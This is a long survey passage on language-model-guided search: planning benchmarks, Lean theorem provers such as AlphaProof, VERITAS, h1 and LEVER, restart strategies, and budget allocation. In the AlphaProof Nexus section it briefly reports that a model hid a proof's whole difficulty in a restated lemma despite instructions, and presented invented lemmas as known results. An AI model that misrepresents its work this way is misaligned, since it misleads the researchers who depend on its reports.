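Gemini 3.1 Pro did best where plans repeat similar patterns of actions. It solved 44 of 45 problems about making and serving sandwiches, compared with 31 for the best planner. On problems about coordinating planetary rovers, it solved 16, compared with 34. Its reasoning showed that it often recognised four of the domains despite the random names, so memory of similar problems may have helped there. In the four it never recognised, it solved only seven fewer problems than with the original names.

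The comparison doesn't hold compute equal. The planners ran on a single processor core and typically finished within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The test also accepted any valid plan, but conventional planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion in *The Illusion of Thinking* (June 2025). They tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini on four puzzles of adjustable size, with 25 samples per size and, for the Claude and DeepSeek models, up to 64,000 tokens per answer. Accuracy fell to near zero beyond a certain size. In the Tower of Hanoi, where the solver moves a stack of disks between pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one, models began to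 fail at about eight disks, which require 255 moves. The models also used fewer reasoning tokens as puzzles neared the size where accuracy collapsed, and giving them the solution method didn't help.

Critics objected that the test treated problems with long answers as hard problems. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that the Tower of Hanoi takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks, but a simple rule determines each move, so no search is necessary. When asked for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet were highly accurate and used fewer than 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that some of the river-crossing puzzles in the original test had no solution.

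Accuracy can also collapse suddenly without a failure of reasoning. A model that gets each move right 99.9 per cent of the time, with independent errors, would complete 88 per cent of 7-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzles, 36 per cent of 10-disk puzzles and under 2 per cent of 12-disk puzzles. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested a variant with ten randomly labelled disks and found that the loss of accuracy was consistent with small random errors accumulating.

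Newer models still showed sharp declines on puzzles of this kind. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles, three of them from the original study. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as they grew, often by more than 50 per cent. They attribute this to brittle reasoning, though accumulated errors could produce a similar curve. Corrêa and colleagues report much better results on the blocks world, the fourth original puzzle. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 of 45 problems from a set with up to 477 blocks, although it didn't have to find the shortest plan. GPT-5 also produced a valid 1,729-step plan for an elevator problem.

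### Language models as writers of heuristics

It takes less compute to have a language model write a heuristic as a short program, which a conventional planner then runs. The planner applies the actions itself, so a bad heuristic can waste time but can't produce an invalid plan. *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) compares such heuristics with FF's heuristic in the same simple Python planner. Heuristics from all but one of the models solved more problems than FF's, and those from DeepSeek-R1 solved the most, 373. In two domains DeepSeek-R1's heuristics gave less accurate guidance than FF's but still solved more problems, because they took less time to compute.

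*Hierarchical Task Network Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2026) extends the method to planners that use recipes for breaking tasks into subtasks. Across seven domains, two standard heuristics failed on the largest problems. Excluding one domain, heuristics written by language models solved all but one of these problems, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best single model. That total counts a problem as solved if any combination of five models, their candidate heuristics and three search algorithms succeeded, so it reflects a much larger budget than a single run. The lead over PANDA, a conventional hierarchical planner, came from the three largest rover problems, on which PANDA ran out of time before its search began.

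## Letting a language model propose the steps

In theorem proving, language models write either the next step of a proof or a complete proof for a checker to test. Most of this work uses Lean, a programming language and proof checker that verifies every step of a proof. Lean users build proofs from tactics, commands that each transform the statement still to be proved.

No program can try every tactic, because a tactic can contain any mathematical expression. To prove that some prime is larger than n, for example, a useful first step is to introduce the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. A program that listed expressions in order of length would generate a great many useless ones before reaching this one. A language model trained on mathematics may write it on the first try.

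### How probabilities direct the search

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next step, and the search uses these probabilities to decide which steps to try first. Most of the effort then goes into a small part of the search space. The space itself stays the same size because the model doesn't rule out any legal steps.

*Exponential Speedups by Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Orseau, Hutter and Lelis, 2024) analyses Levin Tree Search, a method for which the saving can be quantified. The search always visits the position with the lowest d/π, where d is the position's depth and π is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. It reaches any position within 1 + d/π visits.

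To see why, we can take all the positions whose d/π is at most some number θ and look at the endpoints of the branches they form. Their probabilities add up to at most 1. Each endpoint's depth is at most θ times its probability, so the depths add up to at most θ. Every position except the start lies on one of these branches, so there are at most θ positions besides the start.

With ten options at each point, a blind search to depth 20 may have to examine 10²⁰ positions. If a model gives every correct step a probability of 0.8, π is about 0.0115 and the limit is about 1,700 visits. If one of the 20 correct steps has a probability of only 0.001, the limit rises to 1.4 million. If one has a probability of zero, the search never finds that proof.

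When a language model proposes the steps, the search still grows exponentially with the length of the proof, but more slowly. A step that the model proposes with probability p multiplies the amount of search by 1/p, so a probability of 0.8 acts like a branching factor of 1.25.

### Forty steps at once, or ten at a time

Many provers have the model generate a complete proof and start again if it fails. Suppose a proof takes 40 steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.8. An attempt then succeeds with probability 0.8⁴⁰, or about once in 7,500 attempts. An 80-step proof would succeed about once in 57 million attempts.

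Now suppose the proof divides into four lemmas, intermediate results that each take ten steps. An attempt at one lemma succeeds with probability 0.8¹⁰, about 0.107, so each lemma takes about nine attempts on average. The program keeps each lemma once the checker confirms it.

| Method | Attempts | Steps per attempt | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | 7,523 | 40 | about 301,000 |
| Four lemmas | 37 | 10 | about 370 |

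If the checker reported only whether all four proofs were right, and not which ones, the chance of success would fall back to one in 7,500.

Orseau and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for an algorithm that divides its time among searches starting from different positions in the tree. If the ordinary search takes time T, this algorithm takes about q times the qth root of T in the best case, where q is the number of useful starting points. With 7,523 attempts and four starting points, this formula also gives 37.

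### When the assumptions fail

The arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, which they often aren't. Acharya, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *VERITAS*, tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 244 competition problems from the miniF2F benchmark. One attempt per problem solved 55.7 per cent. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, five attempts per problem would have solved 98 per cent. The actual figure was 71.7 per cent, because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

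A single hard step can account for most of the attempts, even when the proof is split into lemmas. If one of the 40 steps has a success probability of 0.001 instead of 0.8, an attempt at the whole proof succeeds about once in 6 million tries. If the proof is split into four lemmas of ten steps each, three of them still take about nine attempts each, and the one containing the hard step takes about 7,500.

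The arithmetic also assumes that the program knows the right lemmas. Suppose it has to guess them and gives up on a lemma after 40 attempts. Each proposed set of four takes at most 1,600 steps, so guessing still takes fewer steps than retrying the whole proof if about one set in 190 is right. The program will also abandon about 4 per cent of the right sets by giving up too early on at least one lemma.

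Orseau and colleagues illustrate how misleading clues slow a search with a tree of depth 100 that has two options at each position and one solution at the bottom. The solution lies below one of 1,000 marked positions at depth 50. Finding all the marked positions and searching below each takes at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ visits, compared with 10³⁰ without the marks. Knowing which mark was right would reduce the number of visits by another factor of 500. They suggest that a promising lemma could serve as a mark in theorem proving. In a follow-up, *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (2026), the search chooses the new starting points from the structure of the search tree, so no model has to propose subgoals.

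### AlphaProof: tree search with reinforcement learning

AlphaProof, from Google DeepMind, searches a tree of Lean proof states. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe a network of 3 billion parameters that takes the current state and produces a list of tactics and an estimate of how many more steps the proof needs. The search repeats three steps:

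1. Follow promising tactics from the start to a state that the search has not yet expanded. The selection formula favours tactics with a high probability and a short estimated distance to a proof, but gives a bonus to those it has rarely tried.
2. Sample new tactics at that state and run them in Lean. Discard any that fail, and merge those that lead to the same state.
3. Estimate the distance from that state to a proof, and use it to update the estimates along the path.

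When a tactic splits a goal into subgoals that must all be proved, the search favours the one that looks hardest. It also samples more tactics at states it visits often.

Few formal problems were available for training, so a language model translated about 1 million problems from ordinary language into 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these, and the network learned from the successes. The translation took about 100,000 days of computing on one TPU, Google's AI chip, and the reinforcement learning took another 80,000. This training reduced the compute that later searches needed. The final network solved about 30 per cent of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 rounds of search each. Earlier versions could not reach that rate even with far more rounds.

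For the hardest problems, AlphaProof trains again on variants of the problem. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of these, such as special cases and generalisations, and the network learns from proving or disproving them.

| Compute per problem | Past IMO problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, training on variants | 53.9% | 45.5% |
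| 500 TPU-days, training on variants | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The largest budget is 360,000 times the smallest but yields only about twice as many solved problems. At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of training on variants of each one. It solved neither of the two combinatorics problems.

### Repairing whole proofs from error messages

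A second design starts from a full draft of a proof and corrects it. In *OProver* (2026), the model receives the theorem, some similar proofs that Lean has already accepted, its own previous attempt and Lean's error messages. It writes a new version, and the loop repeats until Lean accepts a proof or the program reaches a fixed number of rounds. The input includes only the latest attempt, which keeps it short.

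The model's training included 280,000 examples of such repairs. It reached a pass@32 of 93.3 per cent on miniF2F, where pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k independent attempts. On PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates, its pass@32 was 11.3 per cent.

Error messages can also show which part of a failed proof is worth keeping. In an example from Acharya and colleagues, the model tried to prove by contradiction that any number greater than 10 that is both a square and a cube must be at least 64. If the number were less than 64, it would be the square of some x below 8 and the cube of some t below 4, which leaves few cases to check. All five attempts failed at the same point because the automatic tactic they used could not derive that t is below 4.

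Lean accepted the five steps before the error, so VERITAS kept them and gave the model the error and the remaining goal. In its next attempt, the model derived the bound from the fact that larger numbers have larger cubes and finished the proof.

This search raised Claude Haiku 5.5's result on miniF2F from 71.7 to 86.9 per cent, a gain of 37 theorems, for a total of $0.77 in model fees. Ten of the 37 needed no new output from the model, because standard tactics could complete or repair the rejected attempts. Lean's error messages accounted for only four or five of the theorems gained across the two models tested. Continuing beyond the first round of new attempts added 8 to 13 theorems.

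### Dividing a proof into lemmas

*ProofEvolve* (Ye, Guan and colleagues, 2026) bases its search on lemmas. A language model proposes ways to split a goal into lemmas, and Lean checks that the lemmas in each split would together prove the goal. The program can keep several splits of the same goal, and proving every lemma in any one of them proves the goal.

ProofEvolve scores unfinished proofs by the share of lemmas proved. If a goal splits into four lemmas and three have proofs, the score is 0.75. This lets the program compare attempts that Lean would reject as incomplete. But the score can mislead because it gives each lemma in a split equal weight. It would still be 0.75 if the three proved lemmas were trivial and the remaining one were as hard as the original theorem.

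On three competition benchmarks, ProofEvolve solved an average of 57.8 per cent of problems, compared with 50.5 per cent for LEAP and 45.9 per cent for Hilbert, two other systems that divide proofs into lemmas. All three used Claude Opus 4.8 with matched budgets. ProofEvolve also saves proved lemmas for use on later problems. In a separate test on 744 theorems, retrieving relevant proofs from a library of 5,546 raised the solve rate by about four percentage points, while retrieving random ones made no difference.

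Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, applied decomposition to open research problems. Their system, AlphaProof Nexus, runs several copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which write proof sketches with gaps for unproved lemmas and can call AlphaProof to fill them. A cheaper model compares and ranks the sketches, and the system uses the rankings to choose which to develop further.

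The system solved 9 of 353 problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

One of the nine, Erdős problem 125, concerns sums of two numbers, the first written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the second with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether such sums make up a positive share of the whole numbers, in a precise sense called lower density. In an example run, AlphaProof filled every gap in a sketch except one. Gemini then split the remaining gap into three:

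1. Some powers of 3 and 4 are very close to each other.
2. Near such powers, there are gaps between the sums.
3. These gaps make the lower density zero.

After a few more edits, AlphaProof proved all of them in under three minutes.

The failures show how hard it is to find the right lemmas. In a sample of unsolved problems, the best sketches often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different words. The model did this even when instructed not to. Other sketches relied on lemmas that the model described as known results but had invented.

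Tsoukalas and colleagues also tested a much simpler agent, in which each copy of Gemini works alone and revises its proof using Lean's messages. It solved the same nine Erdős problems but cost more on the harder ones.

### h1: one long-running loop

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, tested how far a simple loop could go with an efficient connection to Lean and a larger budget. Their program, released in October 2026, works as follows:

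1. The model edits a file containing the theorem. Lean checks the file after every edit and returns errors and unproved goals. The model can also search Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and test fragments of code.
2. When the model submits the file or reaches a limit on the number of turns, a separate program checks the proof against the original statement. It accepts disproofs too, where the problem allows them.
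3. If the checker rejects the proof, another call to a language model summarises the progress and mistakes so far.
4. The first model continues from the current file with this summary. The loop repeats until the checker accepts a proof or the budget runs out.

The program doesn't specify how to divide the proof or when to change approach, but its instructions tell the model to keep going even if the problem is famous or unsolved.

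Moalla and colleagues compare systems by cost because the number of attempts can be misleading. A single attempt by Goedel-Architect, a system that plans a proof as a network of lemmas, can include up to 16 revisions of the plan. They calculate the cost of each run from its token counts and published prices, which differ for new input, output, and input that the provider has stored from an earlier call. Stored input can cost a hundredth as much as output. They then count the problems solved within a given cap and average the cost over all problems, including unsolved ones.

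On PutnamBench, h1 with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 670 of the 672 problems in a single run. Lower caps gave these results:

| Model | Problems solved | Mean cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.5% | $0.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.4% | $0.69 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 89.0% | $1.08 |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | $5.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 95.5% | $6.63 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.7% | $9.17 |
| GPT-5.5, extra attempts on the last two | 100% | $17.86 |

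The cost per proof rises steeply, which the averages don't show. With GPT-5.5, the first 588 problems cost about $6 each. Dividing the extra spending by the extra proofs gives about $17 for each of the next 54 problems, $61 for each of the next 28, and $2,900 for each of the last two. The last two took eight more attempts each, and the benchmark's maintainers had corrected the statement of one of them by then. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with openly available weights, solved slightly more problems for $1.08 on average than GPT-5.5 did for $5.28.

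With GPT-5.6 Sol, h1 also solved all six problems from the 2026 IMO and 90 of 100 advanced algebra problems from the FATE-X benchmark. It settled 8 of 236 targets listed as open in a collection of research conjectures written in Lean. These included variants of two Erdős problems, three conjectures about integer sequences, two about graphs, and the existence of a certain quantum state. The formal statements of two of the eight had to be corrected first.

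### Extending an attempt instead of repeating it

A fresh attempt gives the model another chance to avoid an early mistake, but it discards everything proved so far. Moalla and colleagues compared the two approaches on five of the Erdős problems, using Gemini 3.1 Pro and 16 runs per problem. A single long attempt succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, at an average cost of $138, including failures. Running three attempts in parallel and stopping at the first success achieved at least the same rate, but cost $202.

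The advantage depended on the problem and the budget, and repeated attempts reached higher success rates when more money was available. Dividing a budget between long and repeated attempts is a separate problem.

h1 also did well against AlphaProof Nexus on these five problems. For this comparison, only the cost of successful searches is available.

| System, with Gemini 3.1 Pro | Success rate | Mean cost of a success |
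|---|---|---|
| h1, one attempt | 82.5% | $121 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, basic agent, three attempts | 75.4% | $191 |
| AlphaProof Nexus, full system, one attempt | 76% | $317 |

In long runs on 100 PutnamBench problems with Gemini 3 Flash, h1 solved 69 with all its tools and 49 when the model could only edit and check the file. It solved 50 when it summarised its progress after every turn, 72 when it did so every ten turns, and 60 when it did so every 200 turns. Frequent summaries make the model reread its context at full price, while very long contexts appear to make it less productive.

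### The case for specialised workflows

Moalla and colleagues argue that researchers should try a strong model in a simple loop before designing an elaborate workflow. Their results support this, but don't show that workflows are useless. They compared h1 with specialised systems on 707 benchmark problems and found two that only a specialised system solved when both used the same model.

MerLean, which repeatedly breaks goals into smaller ones, proved a theorem in group theory with Claude Opus 4.7 in just over three hours, using a plan with 32 parts. With the same model, h1 failed in eleven attempts that used $6,000 and 255 hours of computing. It later proved the theorem with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a better model made up for not having MerLean's workflow, but someone limited to Opus 4.7 would have needed MerLean.

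The other was Erdős problem 125. The full version of AlphaProof Nexus solved it in half of its attempts, while the basic agent had about a 10 per cent chance of solving it in ten attempts. All 16 attempts by h1 ended when Lean timed out, so these failures reflect the connection to Lean more than the value of decomposition.

Workflows can also save money on small budgets. Acharya and colleagues compared VERITAS with a simpler loop that wrote whole proofs and reflected on the errors. With Claude Haiku 5.5, VERITAS solved 212 theorems and the loop solved 205, but the search cost $0.77 with VERITAS and $2.48 with the loop. The loop was their own version of an earlier method and lacked many of h1's tools, so the result doesn't show how h1 would compare with VERITAS.

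Some of h1's results are also less reliable than they look. Most come from one run per setting. On a set of 23 graduate-level theorems, h1 with Claude Opus 4.6 solved 7, 6, 8 and 6 in four runs. Only the best run matched the eight solved by OpenGauss, a system that instructs a coding agent to plan and review its work.

h1 works on a single file, one step at a time. Larger projects may need agents that work in parallel and share results. Moalla and colleagues point to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, in which about 10,000 agents exchanged millions of messages over 88 hours. They expect such systems to need ways to manage files and share work, but would let the agents organise themselves.

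### Why a failed search proves little

A search guided by a model can still be complete. If the model gives every legal step a positive probability, every proof has a finite d/π, so Levin Tree Search will eventually reach it. But this guarantee is useful only if d/π is small enough for the compute budget, and its value is unknown until the proof is found.

In practice, the systems described here lose even that guarantee. AlphaProof samples a limited number of tactics at each state and stops when its budget runs out. h1 follows whatever approaches the model writes and keeps no record of which parts of the search space it has covered. Level saturation, by contrast, rules out all refutations up to a certain depth each time it finishes a level without finding one.

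A failed search doesn't show that a model can't find a proof. Eleven attempts to prove the group theory theorem cost $6,000 and failed, but MerLean had found a proof with the same model. Similarly, the 228 open targets that h1 failed to settle may include some with short proofs that start with a step the model rarely proposes.

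## Dividing a fixed budget among attempts

When a search fails, the user can let it run longer, start it again or try a different method. The best choice depends on how much the running time varies between attempts, and it can vary enormously even with the same solver and problem.

### Heavy-tailed running times

In *Heavy-tailed distributions in combinatorial search*, Gomes, Selman and Crato (1997) believed they were the first to report this extreme kind of variation in a purely computational setting. In a larger study, *Heavy-Tailed Phenomena in Satisfiability and Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, Gomes, Selman and colleagues (2000) tested solvers that build a solution one choice at a time and backtrack (undo a choice) when they reach a contradiction. They made the solvers choose at random between options that looked equally good, then ran them many times on the same problem.

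One problem was to complete a partly filled 11 × 11 grid so that each symbol appears once in every row and column. Half of the 10,000 runs needed at most one backtrack, but 0.5 per cent were unfinished after 100,000 backtracks. On a school timetabling problem, 80 per cent of runs finished within 1,000 backtracks, while 5 per cent were unfinished after a million.

In that study, a distribution of running times is heavy-tailed if the share of runs longer than x shrinks roughly in proportion to x⁻ᵅ for some α below 2. For the grid, α was about 0.47, so doubling the time limit completes only about 28 per cent of the unfinished runs. All eight cases in the study had an α between 0.10 and 0.67. When α is 1 or less, the formula gives an infinite average. The true average is finite because the search tree is finite, but it depends on runs so long and rare that a sample may contain none.

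The likely cause is that a few choices settle most of a problem. A solver that gets these right early finishes almost at once, but one that makes a bad choice near the top of the tree may have to search an exponentially large subtree that contains no solution.

Learned guidance does not always prevent heavy tails. *Left Heavy Tails and the Effectiveness of the Policy and Value Networks* (2022) found them on a minority of its training puzzles in Sokoban, a box-pushing game, even though neural networks guided the search. Random restarts cut the average search effort on those puzzles by orders of magnitude.

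### Restarting after a fixed time

Suppose a randomised search finishes in 1 second with probability one half, and otherwise takes a million seconds. Its average running time is about 500,000 seconds. If the user stops every run after 1 second and restarts with new random choices, half of the runs succeed, so the search takes two runs, or 2 seconds, on average.

In general, the expected total time is the average length of a run, including those cut short, divided by the probability that a run finishes before the cutoff. Gomes and colleagues measured the effect of the cutoff on a large problem about delivering packages by truck and aeroplane:

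| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Mean total backtracks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 8 | 0.16% | 5,509 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 32 | 1.4% | 2,405 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

At the best cutoff, more than 99 per cent of runs fail. Restarts reduced the solution time from 108 minutes for the original solver, which made no random choices, to an average of 95 seconds. That average excludes the runs needed to find a good cutoff, but Gomes and colleagues found that good cutoffs tend to be similar across problems of the same type.

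### Restarting without knowing the distribution

Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman proved in 1993 that someone who knows the distribution of running times can do no better than restart at one well-chosen cutoff, possibly an infinite one. Part of the motivation was Wolfgang Ertel's observation that theorem provers sometimes run for a very long time. For users who don't know the distribution, they proposed runs of these lengths:

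1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each time the program completes a pair of runs of the same length, it does one run of twice that length. The first 15 runs consist of eight of length 1, four of length 2, two of length 4 and one of length 8. Each length therefore gets 8 units of time, a quarter of the total. When the program finishes its first run of the 20th length, each length has had a twentieth of the total time.

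This even division explains the extra time needed when the best cutoff is unknown. If the best cutoff gives an expected time of ℓ, the sequence takes at most a constant times ℓ log ℓ on average. Luby and colleagues also proved that no strategy can improve on this for every distribution by more than a constant factor. In the two-outcome example, with a unit of 1 second, the sequence takes about 2.2 seconds on average, compared with 2 seconds for the best cutoff.

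*Quickly Avoiding a Random Catastrophe* (2025) includes a simpler alternative that draws each run length t at random with probability proportional to 1/t². This also divides the time about evenly between short and long runs, because each range of lengths from one value to its double gets roughly the same expected share of the time.

Gomes and colleagues found that, in practice, Luby's sequence often took too long to reach useful run lengths. Half of its runs last one time unit, so a user who knows that no run can succeed in under a minute should set the unit to at least a minute.

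### When restarts do harm

Restarting helps if a run that has already lasted a long time is less likely to finish soon than a new one. In a long-tailed runtime distribution, a run that has lasted long enough is almost certain to continue for any further fixed period. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarts help with practically every such distribution.

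If every run takes exactly 100 seconds, by contrast, any cutoff below 100 seconds prevents success. Luby's sequence spends 896 seconds on shorter runs before it first reaches a sufficient length, 128 seconds, so it takes 996 seconds in total. *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) describes a later strategy whose expected time is at most a constant times the geometric mean of the running time. The geometric mean never exceeds the ordinary average, so this strategy's expected time is at most a constant factor longer than that of a single uninterrupted run.

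*Counting-Based Search* (2014) found that restarts hurt every heuristic tested on the Market Split Problem, which involves dividing retailers between two branches of a company. Restarts also discard information gathered during a run unless the program saves it. In the comparison described earlier, extending one h1 attempt took less compute than repeating shorter ones, with a similar success rate.

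Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tails on problems with no solution, so restarting helps little on them. A fixed cutoff can also prevent the solver from ever proving that no solution exists. If searching the whole tree takes 10,000 backtracks, a solver that restarts every 16 backtracks will never finish. If the cutoff keeps growing, one run will eventually be long enough to search the whole tree.

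### Portfolios of strategies

A portfolio divides the budget among different strategies instead of repeating one. Suppose strategy A takes 1 second on half of all problems and 10,000 seconds on the rest, while strategy B takes 1 second on the problems where A is slow. Alternating between them solves every problem within about 2 seconds. But if both are slow on the same problems, alternating only doubles the time. A strategy that performs poorly on average can therefore add more to a portfolio than a second good one, if it succeeds on problems where the first fails.

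Comparisons of portfolios must account for the total time allowed. The eight settings of E described earlier together settled about 19 per cent more problems than the baseline alone, but they were allowed eight times as much time per problem. If they split the baseline's 60 seconds equally, each would get 7.5 seconds.

A portfolio can also combine language models with different prices. In *Numina Fuse*, Asher, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave seven models one attempt at each of 52 lemmas in Lean. Each model solved between 45 and 52 lemmas, but the cost per solved lemma, including the cost of failed attempts, ranged from $0.04 to $0.53.

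DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 47 of the 52 lemmas for about $1.90, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 51 for about $21.50. Running DeepSeek first and Sonnet only on the five lemmas it missed would cost about $4 in total at Sonnet's average price per attempt, or more if those five were harder than average. Doubao Seed 2.1 Turbo solved all 52 for about $4.20, so a good single model can be as economical as a sequence of models. Asher and colleagues warn that one run on 52 lemmas cannot reliably rank models with such similar success rates.

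### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a portfolio that contains every possible program. It applies to any problem whose solutions a computer can check. A program of l bits gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the time, so each extra bit halves its share. The shares add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another.

One version works in rounds. In round k, the search runs each program of length l ≤ k for 2ᵏ⁻ˡ steps and checks its output, so the round takes at most 2ᵏ steps. If some program of length l finds and checks a solution in t steps, the search succeeds after fewer than 4 × 2ˡ × t steps, ignoring the overhead of switching between programs.

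The factor 2ˡ does not depend on the problem's size, so Levin's search is as fast as the best program for any given class of problems, up to a constant factor. But if that program is 100 bits long, about 12 characters of text, the constant is at least 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. A solution that the program finds in a microsecond could take the search 40 million billion years. Levin Tree Search, described earlier, divides its effort in a similar way but uses a model's probabilities, so the factor can be small if the model is good.

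Marcus Hutter's refinement, published in 2002, reduces the multiplier to about 5. His algorithm spends part of its time searching for proofs that a program solves the problem within a certain time limit, and most of the rest running the program with the best proven limit. It takes at most about five times as long as any program with such a proof, plus the time needed to calculate the limits and a constant that does not depend on the input. Because that constant includes the search through all possible proofs, it now grows exponentially instead of the multiplier, in this case with the length of the proof required, and can still be far beyond any real budget.

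### The value of another attempt

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed a more practical approach in *Principles of Metareasoning* (1991), in which a program should continue computing while the expected gain from the next computation exceeds the value of the time and money it would use. The difference is called the value of computation. Time and money already spent do not matter, because stopping does not recover them.

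Suppose proving a lemma is worth $50 and each attempt costs $2. Another attempt is worthwhile if it has more than a 4 per cent chance of success. Suppose also that the model can never prove half of these lemmas, and proves each of the others with probability 0.2 per attempt. The first attempt has a 10 per cent chance of success. Each failure makes it more likely that the lemma is one the model cannot prove. The chance of success falls to 4.2 per cent after six failures and 3.5 per cent after seven, so the program should stop after the seventh.

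Looking only one attempt ahead works here because the prospects get worse with every failure. It can fail when the benefit depends on several steps. If a theorem needs four lemmas, proving the first doesn't prove the theorem, so a program that looks one attempt ahead and counts only finished theorems would never start. The program needs to give some value to partial progress or estimate how much compute the rest of the proof will take.

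### A router that learns from failed proofs

Researchers at ETH Zurich applied this idea to Lean. Rögnvaldsson, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing the Cost-Quality Tradeoff of Agentic Theorem Provers in Lean*, built a system that divides a theorem into lemmas, tries to prove the theorem from them, and then tries to prove each lemma it used. After two failed attempts at any of these targets, a small program called a router chooses between another attempt and a new set of lemmas. It continues only if

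predicted chance of success − λ × predicted cost > 0

The predicted token use of an attempt is the average over earlier attempts at the same target. The user chooses λ, the minimum predicted chance of success required per token. If λ is one in a million and an attempt is predicted to take 20,000 tokens, the router continues only while the predicted chance of success is above 2 per cent.

To predict success, the router uses the number of attempts so far and two signals from the failed proofs:

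- Proof similarity measures how much the texts of the proofs resemble each other after the program has standardised their variable names.
- Error diversity is the number of distinct Lean error messages divided by the total number of errors.

The chance of success is higher when the proofs are similar but the errors differ. Rögnvaldsson and colleagues suggest that similar proofs show the model is following a consistent plan, while varied errors suggest trouble with details. If the same error keeps returning, the model is probably stuck.

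The experiment used 85 PutnamBench problems, 42 to train the router and 43 to test it. The comparison system attempted each target at most a fixed number of times. Compute was measured as the number of tokens multiplied by the size of the model.

| Information used to predict success | Average cost reduction |
|---|---|
| Number of attempts | 13.1% |
| Proof similarity and error diversity | 23.6% |
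| All three | 28.9% |
| Number of attempts and the target's true success rate | 62.0% |

The 28.9 per cent figure is an average over a range of success rates. At one setting, the router used 28.4 per cent less compute than the fixed policy and solved 43.6 per cent of the problems, compared with 44.0 per cent for the fixed policy. The last row of the table uses information that no real system would have, and it shows how much compute a better predictor could save.

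A larger version of the same prover had already solved all 85 problems. The test therefore doesn't show how well the router would identify theorems that are far too hard for the prover, where early stopping might save the most compute.

### Pricing an unfinished proof

*LEVER* (Jain, Yao et al., 2026) estimates the cost of finishing the whole proof instead of only the next attempt. LEVER keeps several ways of dividing each goal into lemmas. A language model assigns each unproved goal to one of seven price ranges, from under $0.016 to over $0.512. LEVER adds up the costs of the lemmas in each division and works on the division with the lowest remaining cost. It requests a new division when one seems likely to be cheaper by a factor of at least 1.85.

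On one Putnam problem, the model estimated that proving the theorem would cost $0.72. The first division had three lemmas estimated at $1.54 in total, so LEVER rejected it before trying to prove any of them. The second had two lemmas estimated at $0.91 in total. LEVER proved both, and the whole run cost $1.75.

Jain and colleagues tested LEVER on 80 fairly hard PutnamBench problems against NearAI's agent, which works on the whole proof in a single conversation. Both used DeepSeek V4 Flash, with a limit of $3 per problem. LEVER solved 96.3 per cent of the problems and NearAI's agent solved 80.0 per cent. The mean cost per problem was $0.95 for LEVER and $1.44 for NearAI's agent, counting each unsolved problem as $3. LEVER also solved more problems at every budget from $0.25 upwards.

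These costs assume that both systems get the discount for stored input on 90 per cent of their input tokens. With the discounts each system actually received, LEVER's cost advantage fell from 34 to 16 per cent, and NearAI's agent solved 86.3 per cent within the limit. The choice of problems may also favour LEVER, since Jain and colleagues selected them partly because they had been expensive in an earlier run of NearAI's agent.

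Most of the saving came from shorter conversations. LEVER read 17.9 million input tokens per problem, compared with 42.0 million for NearAI's agent, because it worked on each lemma separately. LEVER rarely rejected a division on price alone, and on a separate set of goals only 34 per cent of its price estimates fell in the right range. The results are therefore better evidence for working on lemmas separately than for the accuracy of LEVER's prices.

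### Repairing one proof or sampling more

A program that can repair failed proofs has to divide its budget between rounds of repair and independent starts. *OProver* compares ways of dividing the same total. With a budget of 256 proof attempts, for instance, the program can start 16 proofs and allow 16 rounds for each, or start 32 and allow 8 rounds for each.

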